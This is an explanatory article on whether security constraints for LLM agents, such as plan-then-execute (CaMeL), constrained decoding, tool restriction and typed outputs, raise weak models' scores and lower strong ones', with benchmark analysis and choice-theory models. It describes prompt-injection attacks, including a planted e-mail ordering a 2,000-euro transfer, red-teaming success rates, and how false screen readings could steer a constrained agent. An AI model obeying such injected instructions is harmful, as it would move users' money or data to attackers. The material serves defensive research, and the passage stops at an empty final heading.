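# Do Safety Constraints Help Weaker AI Models and Hold Back Stronger Ones?

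## What are these constraints, and what is claimed about them?

Developers of AI systems often restrict the language model inside them by fixing its plan in advance, forcing its output into a format, shortening its list of tools, or accepting only answers of a declared type. They usually do this for security, but several research groups have reported that the restrictions also raise the scores of small models and lower those of frontier models, the most capable ones available. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues made the best-known version of this claim in a January 2026 study of agents that operate a computer through its screen. They reported that when the whole plan was fixed in advance, small open-source models improved by up to 19%, while frontier models retained up to 57% of their performance. Both numbers depend on what the comparison holds constant, and a later section examines them.

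### Agents, harnesses and prompt injection

A language model on its own turns text into more text. An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools and reading their results. For example, someone might ask an assistant with access to their e-mail and bank account to pay the plumber's bill that came today. The model writes a tool call, such as read_email. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the e-mail to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its next call, perhaps send_money, and the loop continues until it gives a final answer. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into six steps and points out that the trouble starts when the owner's request, which the agent should obey, and the e-mail, which anyone could have written, end up in the same stretch of text.

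The harness is the set of prompts and code around the model that control what it sees, what it may do and what happens to its output. Engineers use the shorthand "agent = model + harness", which *Harness Engineering* (2026) credits to a series of posts from the software company LangChain. The harness can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), Pan, Zou and colleagues ran the small model gpt-5.4-mini on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. It scored 36.0% inside a code harness that an automated optimiser had produced using a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. When Pan and colleagues rewrote that harness as plain-language instructions, the score rose to 57.3%. All the constraints discussed here are parts of a harness, so a developer can add them without retraining the model.

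In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in data an agent reads in order to change what the agent does. A stranger might send the agent's owner an e-mail saying that the agent must transfer 2,000 euros to a certain account before paying any bill. The model receives that sentence in the same form as the owner's request and may act on it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, calls this agent hijacking. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the weakness to an old problem in computer security, the lack of a clear line between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

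Better training has made prompt injections harder but has not stopped them. CAISI's testers, working with the UK AI Security Institute, wrote new attacks for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted the known ones, and the success rate rose from 11% to 81%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and successfully attacked each of the 13 frontier models at least once. Results like these are the case for structural defences. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model may be fooled and relies on the surrounding system to prevent untrusted text from triggering a harmful action.

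### Four structures

In plan-then-execute, the agent commits to its actions before it reads any untrusted data. For the plumber's bill, the plan might be to open today's e-mail from the plumber, find the amount due, and send that amount to the plumber's saved account. The stranger's message cannot add a transfer, because the software carries out only the steps in the plan, but it can still corrupt the data those steps use. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a poisoned calendar entry cannot make the agent send an extra e-mail but can rewrite the body of the one it was going to send. A stricter version divides the work between a planner, which writes the plan without seeing untrusted data, and a quarantined model, which reads that data but cannot choose actions. Ordinary code puts the quarantined model's answer into the payment without showing it to the planner.

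Apart from security, *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends the pattern for predictability and efficiency, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suspect that simply asking for an explicit plan may help an agent do its job. But a plan written in advance can't specify steps that depend on what the agent reads, such as "do what the plumber's e-mail asks". For everyday e-mail and calendar work, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss from this, as long as the plan can express instructions like "one message to each regular collaborator, however many there are".

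Constrained decoding works at a much lower level, on the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model writes one at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one using those probabilities. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a required format. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes a checker that takes the text so far, tests each candidate token against the rules, and returns a mask with a 1 for every permitted token and a 0 for the rest. If token j had probability p_j and its mask value is m_j, its new probability is m_j p_j divided by the sum of m_i p_i over all tokens. This gives forbidden tokens a probability of zero and rescales the permitted ones so that their probabilities sum to 1.

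When an assistant writing a send_money call reaches the recipient field, a mask that allows only the account owner's saved payees makes it impossible to write a stranger's account number. Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) built a defence of this kind in *Only What You've Signed up For*, with a policy for each task that limits tool names, recipients and destinations. They tested it on diffusion language models, which revise a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, and no attack succeeded when the policy was correct. A mask that enforces only grammar doesn't give this protection, because a transfer to a thief can be grammatically valid.

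Most engineers nevertheless want grammatical output from the technique. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) explain in *JSONSchemaBench* that another program often reads the output and needs an exact structure, which an unconstrained model does not guarantee. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) reports that the method makes small models much more accurate, because restricting the output to declared tool names removes malformed calls entirely. It also warns that a list of permitted tool names tends to rule out the legitimate option of calling no tool.

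Tool restriction limits an agent to a subset of its tools or permitted actions. If the owner asks only for a summary of the morning's mail, the harness can withdraw send_money until the summary is done, so the stranger's message cannot trigger a payment in the meantime. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests a version in which the model picks the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data. This does not protect the agent when the owner's task and the attack need the same tool, such as when the owner wants a bill paid. The task and the attack overlapped in this way in 17% of the test cases.

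A short list of tools also prevents accidents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a file assistant with unrestricted use of the command line might delete many files even without an attacker. A longer list also gives the model more to read, since every tool comes with a description. *InData* (2025), whose experiments gave each model 100 tools, describes both the longer input and the search for the right tool as added difficulty.

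A typed output is an answer limited to a declared type, such as a number, a yes or no, or one item from a list. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model send the model that chooses actions only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a vetted list. When asked for the amount due, the quarantined model can return 140 but not a sentence about transferring 2,000 euros, even if the stranger's text has taken it over completely. They also cap the length of any list of values, since a long enough run of numbers could spell out a message. Their shopping agent reduces each customer review to two integers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The quarantined model can still return a false value, such as 1,400 instead of 140, and Jacob and colleagues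 place misleading data outside the attacks they defend against.

Typed outputs appeal for reliability because code can compare a number with a spending limit, or branch on a yes or no, without interpreting prose. Developers usually enforce the types by constrained decoding, and the quarantined model comes from the stricter form of plan-then-execute. These constraints are therefore often used together, so an experiment on one named defence may be testing two or three at once.

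### AgentDojo and its measures

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich introduced in 2024. It simulates four settings, or suites, with working tools and made-up data. One of its banking tasks closely resembles the plumber example. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while an attacker wants as much money as possible sent elsewhere. Code then checks the simulated accounts and inboxes to determine who succeeded. The benchmark pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same suite, which produced 629 cases in the first version and produces 949 now.

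| Suite | User tasks | Pairs in 2024 | Pairs now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (e-mail, calendar, files) | 40 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 21 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 629 | 949 |

*SecOPD* (2026) shows that all of the growth is in Workspace. At least some of it comes from *AgentDojo-Inspect*, an extended copy of the benchmark whose new attacks on bulk user data later went into the main version. Workspace now accounts for 59% of an average over pairs, compared with 41% of an average over tasks.

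Benign utility, the share of tasks completed when nobody is attacking, is the most important measure of whether a constraint helps or hurts. With 97 tasks, a model that completes half of them has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a gain of two or three points in one run is weak evidence that the constraint helped.

Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task despite the injection. Debenedetti and colleagues count a pair only if the attack also caused no side effects. *SecOPD* considers only the user's task, so the same run can count as a success for both the user and the attacker. The measure also has a flaw. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that in the bill-paying task, the injected text can replace the bill's contents, leaving the agent without the details it needs to pay.

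Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves the goal. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, compute it on 929 of the 949 pairs, because the attack in the other 20 requires only a sentence in the final answer and no tool call. A low rate can be a sign of incompetence. Debenedetti and colleagues found the more capable models of 2024 easier to attack, and suggested that weak models often fail at the attacker's task just as they fail at the user's. Xu and colleagues see the same tendency among undefended open models in 2026, but in CAISI's contest, which used human attackers and frontier models, robustness did not vary consistently with capability.

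Wang and colleagues raise a more serious objection to benchmarks of this type, which is that most of their tasks are fully specified in the user's request. A defence that stops what the agent reads from changing its plan therefore does little harm to its performance on them. Real assignments often depend on a configuration file or on a condition that the agent must check along the way, so AgentDojo may understate how much plan-then-execute limits an agent's ability to complete tasks.

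Some studies, including one by Foerster and colleagues, report pass@k, the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so an agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Using this figure assumes that someone can identify the successful attempt, which is reasonable for a draft or code with tests but much less so for a bank transfer. Repetition also helps attackers. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five attacks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

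### Three claims, and two slippery words

People who say that constraints favour weaker models may mean any of three things. The gain claim is that a constraint raises a weak model's score. The loss claim is that a constraint lowers a weak model's score less than a strong model's. The gap claim is that a constraint narrows the difference between their scores. Some invented scores show how easily one of these claims can be true while another is false. A model's share retained is its score with the constraint divided by its score without it.

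| Weak model | Strong model | Does the weak model gain? | Share retained, weak and strong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 → 24 | 80 → 60 | Yes | 120% and 75% | 60 → 36 |
| 20 → 18 | 80 → 60 | No | 90% and 75% | 60 → 42 |
| 20 → 12 | 80 → 60 | No | 60% and 75% | 60 → 48 |
| 20 → 24 | 80 → 88 | Yes | 120% and 110% | 60 → 64 |

In the third row, the gap narrows even though the weak model loses proportionally more. In the bottom row, the weak model improves but falls further behind. If cost means percentage points lost, the cost claim and the gap claim are equivalent. They differ only when cost means the share lost. The gap claim is also the easiest to satisfy, since a constraint that stopped every model from doing anything would close the gap completely. Foerster and colleagues' 19% is relevant to the gain claim. Their 57% is a share retained, which is half of what a test of the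 cost claim would need.

"Weak" can mean that a model has few parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), belongs to an older generation, or scores low on the test in question. These definitions often rank models differently. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues reported that the models of the time, including commercial flagships, solved fewer than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks. Two years later Xu and colleagues measured an average of 59.4% for 15 undefended open models, 13 of which had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. The benchmark had some repairs between the two studies, but a small model from 2026 clearly performs close to what counted as strong in 2024, so a result about "small models" from one year may not apply to the other.

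Authors also don't always separate size from ability when they describe their findings. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) treats smaller and less capable models as one group when it concludes that constrained decoding acts as a safety net for them. The most striking drop it reports is for Hermes-4-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, whose score fell from 92.5% to 35.0% under the constraint. That model is large and also scored well on the test without the constraint, so the result doesn't show whether either property contributed to the fall.

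Training, and not just size, can affect whether a model benefits from more tools. *TimeART* (2026) varied the number of tools available for answering questions about data series. Increasing the number from 5 to 21 lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with no special training in using the tools, from 43.48% to 40.31%. The same increase raised accuracy from 48.50% to 57.05% for a model that had learned what each tool could do.

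## How can taking options away improve performance?

Removing options cannot help a model that always picks the best one available. It will make the same choice if the best option remains and a worse one if that option is removed. This assumes that considering the options uses no resources and that nobody else, such as an attacker, reacts to which options are available. So if a small model scores higher when it has to follow a plan written in advance, as Foerster and colleagues reported, either it had been choosing badly or the constraint did more than remove options.

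### A chooser who makes mistakes

A standard formula describes a chooser who usually prefers better actions but sometimes errs. Each action a has a value v(a), and the chooser picks it with probability proportional to exp(b·v(a)), where b measures skill:

P(a) = exp(b·v(a)) / [sum of exp(b·v(i)) over every action i on the menu]

At b = 0 the chooser picks at random. As b grows, the probability of picking the best action approaches 1. For any finite b above 0, the chooser is more likely to pick a better action than a worse one, so a large mistake is less likely than a small one.

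The formula goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) brought it into game theory in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses noisily and expects the others to do the same. As the errors shrink to zero, play approaches a subset of the Nash equilibria, the outcomes in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to data from a variety of experiments. A good fit is limited evidence, however, because Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, without further assumptions about the errors, the general theory can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any normal form game. The formula above is stricter, because it never makes a worse action more likely than a better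 one. Even so, we can't explain a constraint's benefit by saying that b was low unless we have separate evidence that it was.

In a language model, b describes how closely the model's choices follow the true values. It differs from the sampling temperature, which controls how closely the model follows its own ranking of the next tokens. A model with a poor ranking has a low b even at temperature zero.

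Suppose an agent has ten actions for handling the plumber's bill. The best, worth 1, is to check whether the plumber has since sent a correction and then pay the right amount. Paying the amount in today's e-mail without checking is worth 0.8. The other eight, such as paying the wrong person or writing a tool call that doesn't run, are worth 0. A constraint then leaves only two actions, the one worth 0.8 and one worth 0.

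For a poor chooser with b = 1, the best action has weight exp(1) = 2.72, the second-best has exp(0.8) = 2.23, and each worthless action has exp(0) = 1. The weights add up to 12.94, so the expected value is (2.72 × 1 + 2.23 × 0.8) / 12.94, or 0.35. The constraint raises it to (2.23 × 0.8) / 3.23, or 0.55. For a good chooser with b = 5, the constraint lowers the expected value from 0.91 to 0.79. The constraint switches from helping to hurting near b = 2.94, where the expected value is 0.73 with or without it.

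The table gives these expected values along with those for two other constraints, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Skill b | No constraint | Only the 0.8 action and one worthless action left | Seven worthless actions removed | Working program required first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
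| 5 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

### Errors removed, options removed, work added

The constraint leaves only two actions, which cuts how often the poor chooser picks a worthless one from 62% to 31%. This is the *errors removed* effect. The good chooser picked a worthless action only 4% of the time without the constraint, so it has little to gain, and it loses the action it used to pick 70% of the time. Losing that action is the *options removed* effect. Any constraint that removes actions can have both effects, and the balance between them depends on the chooser.

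Whether a constraint helps also depends on which actions it removes. If it removes seven of the eight worthless actions and leaves both useful ones, the expected value rises at every level of skill, because the numerator of the fraction stays the same while the denominator shrinks. Weak models benefit most, with the gain falling from 0.41 at b = 1 to 0.03 at b = 5 and less than 0.001 at b = 10.

A constraint can keep the best action and still lower a chooser's score. If it removes only the 0.8 action, the poor chooser falls from 0.35 to 0.25, because much of its score came from that action, while the good chooser rises from 0.91 to 0.95. This is the reverse of the reported pattern, and it comes from the same formula.

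In all of these cases, removing an option helps only if it is worth less than what the chooser would average without it. This follows, for a single chooser, from a result in Sheshinski (2003), *Bounded Rationality and Socially Optimal Limits on Choice in a Self-Selection Model*, which applied Luce's formula to how many options a government should offer its citizens. The 0.8 action is therefore worth keeping until the chooser can average more than 0.8 without it, which happens at about b = 3.5.

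Taken literally, the rule would mean that developers should leave every model only the best action. They can't, because they fix the menu of actions before they know what the task will need. The government in Sheshinski's model has the same problem, since it must offer everyone the same menu even though different options suit different people. He shows that a single option is best for people who choose at random or somewhat better than that. Past some level of skill, the menu should grow, and perfect choosers should get every option. In his main example, people choose between working and retiring, and removing the choice becomes worthwhile at surprisingly low error rates. That result depends on the utility functions he assumed, but the reason for widening the menu also applies to agents. A short menu hurts a strong model when the best action varies by task and is sometimes missing from the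 menu.

Some constraints also give the model extra work. A strict form of plan-then-execute, for example, requires the agent to write a complete program before it reads any e-mail. This effect is *work added*. To model it in the same way, suppose the agent must pick one of nine candidate programs, only one of which runs, and that it picks with its usual skill, b. Its chance of success is exp(b) / (exp(b) + 8), which is 25% at b = 1 and 95% at b = 5. If the program runs, the agent gets its unconstrained score. Otherwise it gets zero.

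The share retained, shown in the last column of the table, rises with skill from 25% at b = 1 to 95% at b = 5, so this constraint favours strong models. The loss in points rises from 0.16 at b = 0 to 0.29 at b = 2, then falls to 0.05 at b = 5. It starts low because the weakest chooser had little to lose. An experiment that included only weak and middling models could therefore show the loss in points growing with skill, even though it falls at higher skill levels.

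### Small gains over many steps

An agent makes many choices in one task, so small differences in accuracy per step lead to large differences in how many tasks it completes. Suppose a task takes ten steps and any mistake ruins it. A weak model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 0.9^10 = 35% of its tasks, and a strong model at 99% completes 90%. The table adds the three effects one at a time, using invented numbers.

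| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 35% | 90% |
| The constraint halves the errors at each step | 60% | 95% |
| It also rules out a necessary action in one task in ten | 54% | 86% |
| It also requires a program, which the weak model gets right 60% of the time and the strong model 98% | 32% | 84% |

In the second row, cutting the weak model's per-step error rate by five points raises its score by 25 points. The third row reproduces the reported pattern, with the weak model scoring 19 points higher than without the constraint and the strong model about 5 points lower. In the last row, each model keeps only about 93% of its original score, so a moderate amount of added work can erase the benefit for weak models.

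Real agents can often recover from a mistake, for example by reading an error message and trying again, so their errors compound less than this. Blocking an error the model would have fixed anyway therefore improves performance less than the table suggests.

### How much freedom to give a delegate

Economists have studied a related problem, in which a boss (the "principal") hands a decision to someone who knows more but wants something slightly different. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyses a version in which the principal cannot pay for good decisions and can only commit to a set of permitted decisions, from which the delegate picks. Bengt Holmström first analysed this problem in 1977. *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent* (Semenov, 2012) summarises his two main findings: delegates should get more freedom the better informed they are and the closer their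 preferences are to the principal's.

In a simple case of Semenov's model, the right decision depends on a number between 0 and 1 that only the delegate can see, with every value equally likely. The delegate wants the decision to equal that number, while the principal wants it to be 0.1 higher. The principal's best policy is to forbid decisions below 0.2 and allow all others. If the disagreement grows to 0.3, the best minimum rises to 0.6.

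Semenov adds the case of a delegate who may not have learned the number. This delegate generally gets fewer choices, and the best menu can leave out the middle options to stop an uninformed delegate from settling on the average. When the disagreement is moderate, however, the permitted decisions span a wider range than they would for a delegate who is certain to know the number.

In this theory, a delegate may choose badly out of ignorance or because its aims differ, two reasons for a restriction that the noisy-chooser formula does not distinguish. Ignorance should fade as models improve. However, a prompt injection gives an agent someone else's aims, and a more skilful agent will pursue those more effectively. A developer may therefore have good reason to keep a security constraint on a strong model even after the constraint stops raising the model's score on ordinary tasks.

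### Masks and shields in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, directly tested what happens when an agent loses its bad options. They trained agents to gather resources in a simple strategy game. At each step, the agent had to choose a map square containing a unit to command, and usually only two squares were valid. A random pick was valid one time in eight on a 4×4 map and about one time in 290 on a 24×24 map.

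Some agents trained with a mask that gave invalid squares a near-zero probability, much as constrained decoding does with tokens. Others could pick any square, and in most versions they received a penalty for picking an invalid one. The masked agents reached a score of 40, which counted as solving the task, on all four map sizes. With the best choice of penalty, the unmasked agents also reached 40 on the smallest map. On the largest map, they averaged no more than 0.5 under any penalty setting. The mask helped more as the share of useless options grew, as the formula predicts for a beginner.

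The rules of the game determine which squares are valid, so this mask never removed a good move. Safety rules are harder to turn into a mask, because an action can be harmless now and make an accident unavoidable later. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* by computing a "shield" from written safety rules and a rough model of the environment. A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Either way, it blocks only actions that could lead to a violation.

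One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The inflow is at most 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though the tank would not overflow for another few seconds.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task. The shielded agents learned faster in grid mazes, in a driving simulation and with the water tank. In the driving simulation, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the score. The water tank is the clearest parallel to the formula. Agents with and without a shield both reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones got there much sooner, so the shield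 helped the learner while it was weak and didn't hold it back once it was strong.

The maze results are less clear. In one maze, only one agent found the best route. It was a shielded agent that submitted three ranked actions at a time and received no penalty when the shield overruled it. The other shielded agents settled on a worse route. Some of the faster learning may also have come from extra feedback, since an agent in the mazes learned about at least two actions whenever the shield replaced its choice.

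The main drawback, which Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. Such a model is easy to write for a water tank. It is harder for an agent that reads e-mail, because the same money transfer can be a payment or a theft depending on who asked for it. A developer who can't write a rule that tells them apart will have to block some legitimate transfers along with the thefts. Much of the performance that strong models lose under safety constraints may come from such imprecise rules.

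### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats options as unrelated, but they often aren't. Sheshinski cites a well-known objection in which a commuter chooses between a car and a red bus, and the city adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Under the formula, the commuter becomes less likely to drive, although nothing relevant has changed. Lists of tools can contain similar near-duplicates. Suppose the eight worthless actions in the first example were one useless tool under eight names, and the agent treated them as one. The poor chooser would then score 0.76 without any constraint. Removing seven of the names would not change the score, and leaving only the 0.8 action and a worthless one would lower it to 0.55 instead of raising it.

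Whether limiting options helps also depends on the kind of mistake people make. Mikhalishchev, in *Optimal Menu when Agents Make Mistakes*, finds that a planner should limit the menu when people are fairly likely to misjudge what the options are like. When people misjudge their own tastes, limiting the menu helps only if they choose at random. For an AI agent, the closest equivalents are misunderstanding what a tool does and misunderstanding what the user wants. If the comparison holds, a short tool list should help more when the agent misunderstands its tools.

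Another simplification is that b stays fixed when the constraint is added. Huang and Ontañón tested the opposite change by training agents with the mask and then removing it. The average score fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest, where the agents chose an invalid square about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. Their mathematics suggests this happens because the learning signal for a forbidden action is zero under the mask, so the agent never learns that the action is bad.

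Language models usually learn without a constraint, and a developer adds it later. An unfamiliar format or procedure might then make the model choose worse among the options it still has. The drop in performance would look like an effect of losing options, but it might disappear with practice. Masking tokens one at a time raises a further issue, and the section on output formats covers a proof about it.

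Finally, a harness can supply abilities the model lacks. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, consider a model that can determine only whether two points on a map are directly connected. A simple program that calls the model repeatedly and keeps a list of visited points can find whether any route connects two distant points. They prove, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, that no model of fixed depth can do this for every map in a single pass, even with a short written chain of reasoning.

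They found a similar gap in practice. The small model Qwen3-1.7B solved 43.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems inside a harness that called it 85 times per problem and combined the answers. After training on transcripts of those runs, the same model working alone levelled off near 36%, and closing the gap required a model more than twice the size. A plan written as code may give a small model some of the same help, because ordinary software runs the loops and stores the intermediate results. If we compared scores with and without the plan, we would count that help as errors removed, even if the model's choices were no better than before.

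## Does fixing the whole plan in advance help a small computer-use agent?

Foerster and colleagues reported their 19% gain for a system in which GPT-5, a much stronger model, wrote the plan and the small model only read the screen. The system also had three attempts at each task, while the small model working alone had one. With a single attempt, the system solved slightly fewer tasks than the small model did alone.

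### How CaMeL works

The system adapts CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a strict form of plan-then-execute. Edoardo Debenedetti, the lead author of AgentDojo, introduced it with another team in 2025. The planner receives the user's request and a description of each tool, and writes the whole job as a Python program. For the plumber's bill, a simplified program might look like this:

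```
mail   = find_email(sender="plumber", date="today")
amount = ask_quarantined_model("How much is due?", mail, type=number)
send_money(recipient="plumber", amount=amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the e-mail and stores it in the variable `mail`, whose contents the planner never receives. It passes the e-mail to the quarantined model, which must return a number, and then sends that amount to the saved payee. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, it can check these labels against a security policy, for example to stop private data from going to an unauthorised recipient.

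*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting protection "control-flow integrity". Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new one.

In return, the planner has to write code for data it has not seen. An ordinary agent can work out the layout of a tool's output by looking at it, but a CaMeL planner must know the layout beforehand. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a full description of every tool's output to their benchmarks before CaMeL achieved reasonable scores. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67% and attribute many of the failures to security policies that treat all untrusted data as equally risky. Such policies can't explain the losses in the computer-use experiments, because Foerster and colleagues left them out, as a click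 has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

### Planning for an unseen screen

A computer-use agent normally looks at a new screenshot before every action. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write all the actions in advance instead, with branches for the different things the screen might show. Their system, CaMeL-CUA-NOVA (CaMeL-NOVA for short), instructs the planner to build its program from three kinds of step:

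- **Observe.** The program asks the quarantined model to summarise the screenshot, or reads text from the accessibility tree, the structured list of buttons and labels that applications provide for screen readers.
- **Verify.** A model compares the summary with a guess the planner wrote beforehand, such as "we are on the desktop", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
- **Act.** The program asks for the coordinates of a button or field, clicks or types there, and checks whether the screen changed.

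One task was to "browse the natural products database", starting from the website drugs.com. The right route leads through a page about medications to a list of categories. GPT-5's program first checks whether the screen shows a website, an empty browser page or the desktop, and has a branch for each. It tries four descriptions of the button that closes a cookie notice. If a website is already open, it tries that site's own search box before searching the wider web. Gemini 3 Pro's program has fewer branches and leaves the site to look for other databases from the model's background knowledge.

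These programs averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo programs. The constraint therefore adds a great deal of work, and the planner does nearly all of it. About 24 of the 40 branches depended on a model's reading of the screen, so an attacker who can produce a false reading may still steer the agent from one planned branch to another.

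### The 19% gain

Foerster and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop applications such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Scripts check whether the agent succeeded, except on 30 tasks that have no automatic check and count as solved by default. The small model was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters trained to operate computers from screenshots.

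| System | Attempts per task | Solved, out of 339 checkable tasks | Score with the 30 automatic successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS alone | 1 | 60 | 24.4% |
| CaMeL-NOVA with UI-TARS | 1 | 51 | 22.0% |
| CaMeL-NOVA with UI-TARS | 2 | 70 | 27.1% |
| CaMeL-NOVA with UI-TARS | 3 | 77 | 29.0% |

The 19% gain, or 4.6 points, comes from comparing a score of 29.0 over three attempts with a score of 24.4 on one. With one attempt each, CaMeL-NOVA scores 85% as high as UI-TARS on the checkable tasks, or 90% as high with the automatic successes included. That difference of nine tasks could easily be chance, so the one-attempt result is weak evidence of harm and no evidence of a gain.

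Three attempts would also have helped UI-TARS working alone. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran it on OSWorld three times without isolation. It solved an average of 25.3% of tasks per run, close to the baseline above, but only 15.2% in all three runs, so it solved some tasks in one or two runs and failed them in the others.

Those two figures limit the share of tasks UI-TARS could have solved at least once in three attempts. It averaged 3 × 0.253 = 0.759 successes per task. Tasks it solved every time account for 3 × 0.152 = 0.456 of these, which leaves 0.303. The other tasks it solved make up another 15% of the benchmark if it solved each twice, or 30% if it solved each once. Its score with three attempts was therefore between about 30% and 45%, compared with 29.0% for CaMeL-NOVA. The two studies used separate set-ups, so a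 difference of a point or two means little, but the extra attempts alone are enough to explain the whole reported gain.

The system also had several advantages over UI-TARS alone. GPT-5 wrote every plan in the main results, the plans could use the accessibility tree as a second source of information, and further model calls checked whether a proposed click matched the instruction. Foerster and colleagues credit the strong planner with improving the small agent's performance. The finding is useful for anyone who wants to keep screenshots on a local machine while a commercial model does the planning, but it doesn't show that a small model does better when it has fewer options.

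The results on individual tasks also suggest that a different model was making the decisions. In one attempt, CaMeL-NOVA solved only 25 of the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had originally solved. If those 25 come from the same runs as the 51 in the table, the other 26 were tasks that UI-TARS had failed. The set of tasks an agent solves changes somewhat whenever it repeats a benchmark, but a constraint that only blocked UI-TARS's mistakes should have kept most of its original successes.

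### The 57% retained

The figure for frontier models comes from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the screen and GPT-5 planned. CaMeL-NOVA solved 62 of 109 tasks (57%) within five attempts and 31 (28%) in one. The 109 tasks were those Claude had solved without the constraint, in a single attempt of at most 15 steps. Foerster and colleagues set the step limit to save time and money. It lowered Claude's OSWorld score to 37.7%, from a published 58.1% with 50 steps, so the 57% is a share of fewer tasks than Claude can solve with more steps.

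It also measures something different from the 19%. A test that includes only tasks the model has already solved can show a loss but never a gain, whereas UI-TARS's 19% includes credit for tasks it had failed before. The next table uses the same measure to compare the three models that Foerster and colleagues tested. GPT-5 wrote the plans for all three.

| Model reading the screen | Tasks it had solved alone | Solved again in one attempt | Solved again in five attempts |
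|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 42% | 65% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 29% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28% | 57% |

The small model also loses heavily on this measure. It still keeps the largest share, but each row covers different tasks, and Claude's longer list probably includes harder ones. When Foerster and colleagues ran all three models on UI-TARS's 60 tasks, the differences almost disappeared. With five attempts, the system solved 39 tasks with UI-TARS, 40 with OpenCUA and 41 with Claude. With one attempt, it solved 25, 22 and 23, respectively.

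So once GPT-5 does the planning, it hardly matters which of these models reads the screen. This could produce the reported pattern even if the constraint corrected no mistakes. Suppose CaMeL-NOVA would solve about 51 of the 339 checkable tasks in one attempt, whichever model read the screen. UI-TARS, which solved 60 alone, would keep 85% of its score, and Claude, which solved 109, would keep 47%. The weaker model would lose less and the gap would close, but only because GPT-5 was making the decisions in both cases. Any harness that used the same third model to make the decisions would have a similar effect, whether or not it made the agent safer.

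### The missing comparison

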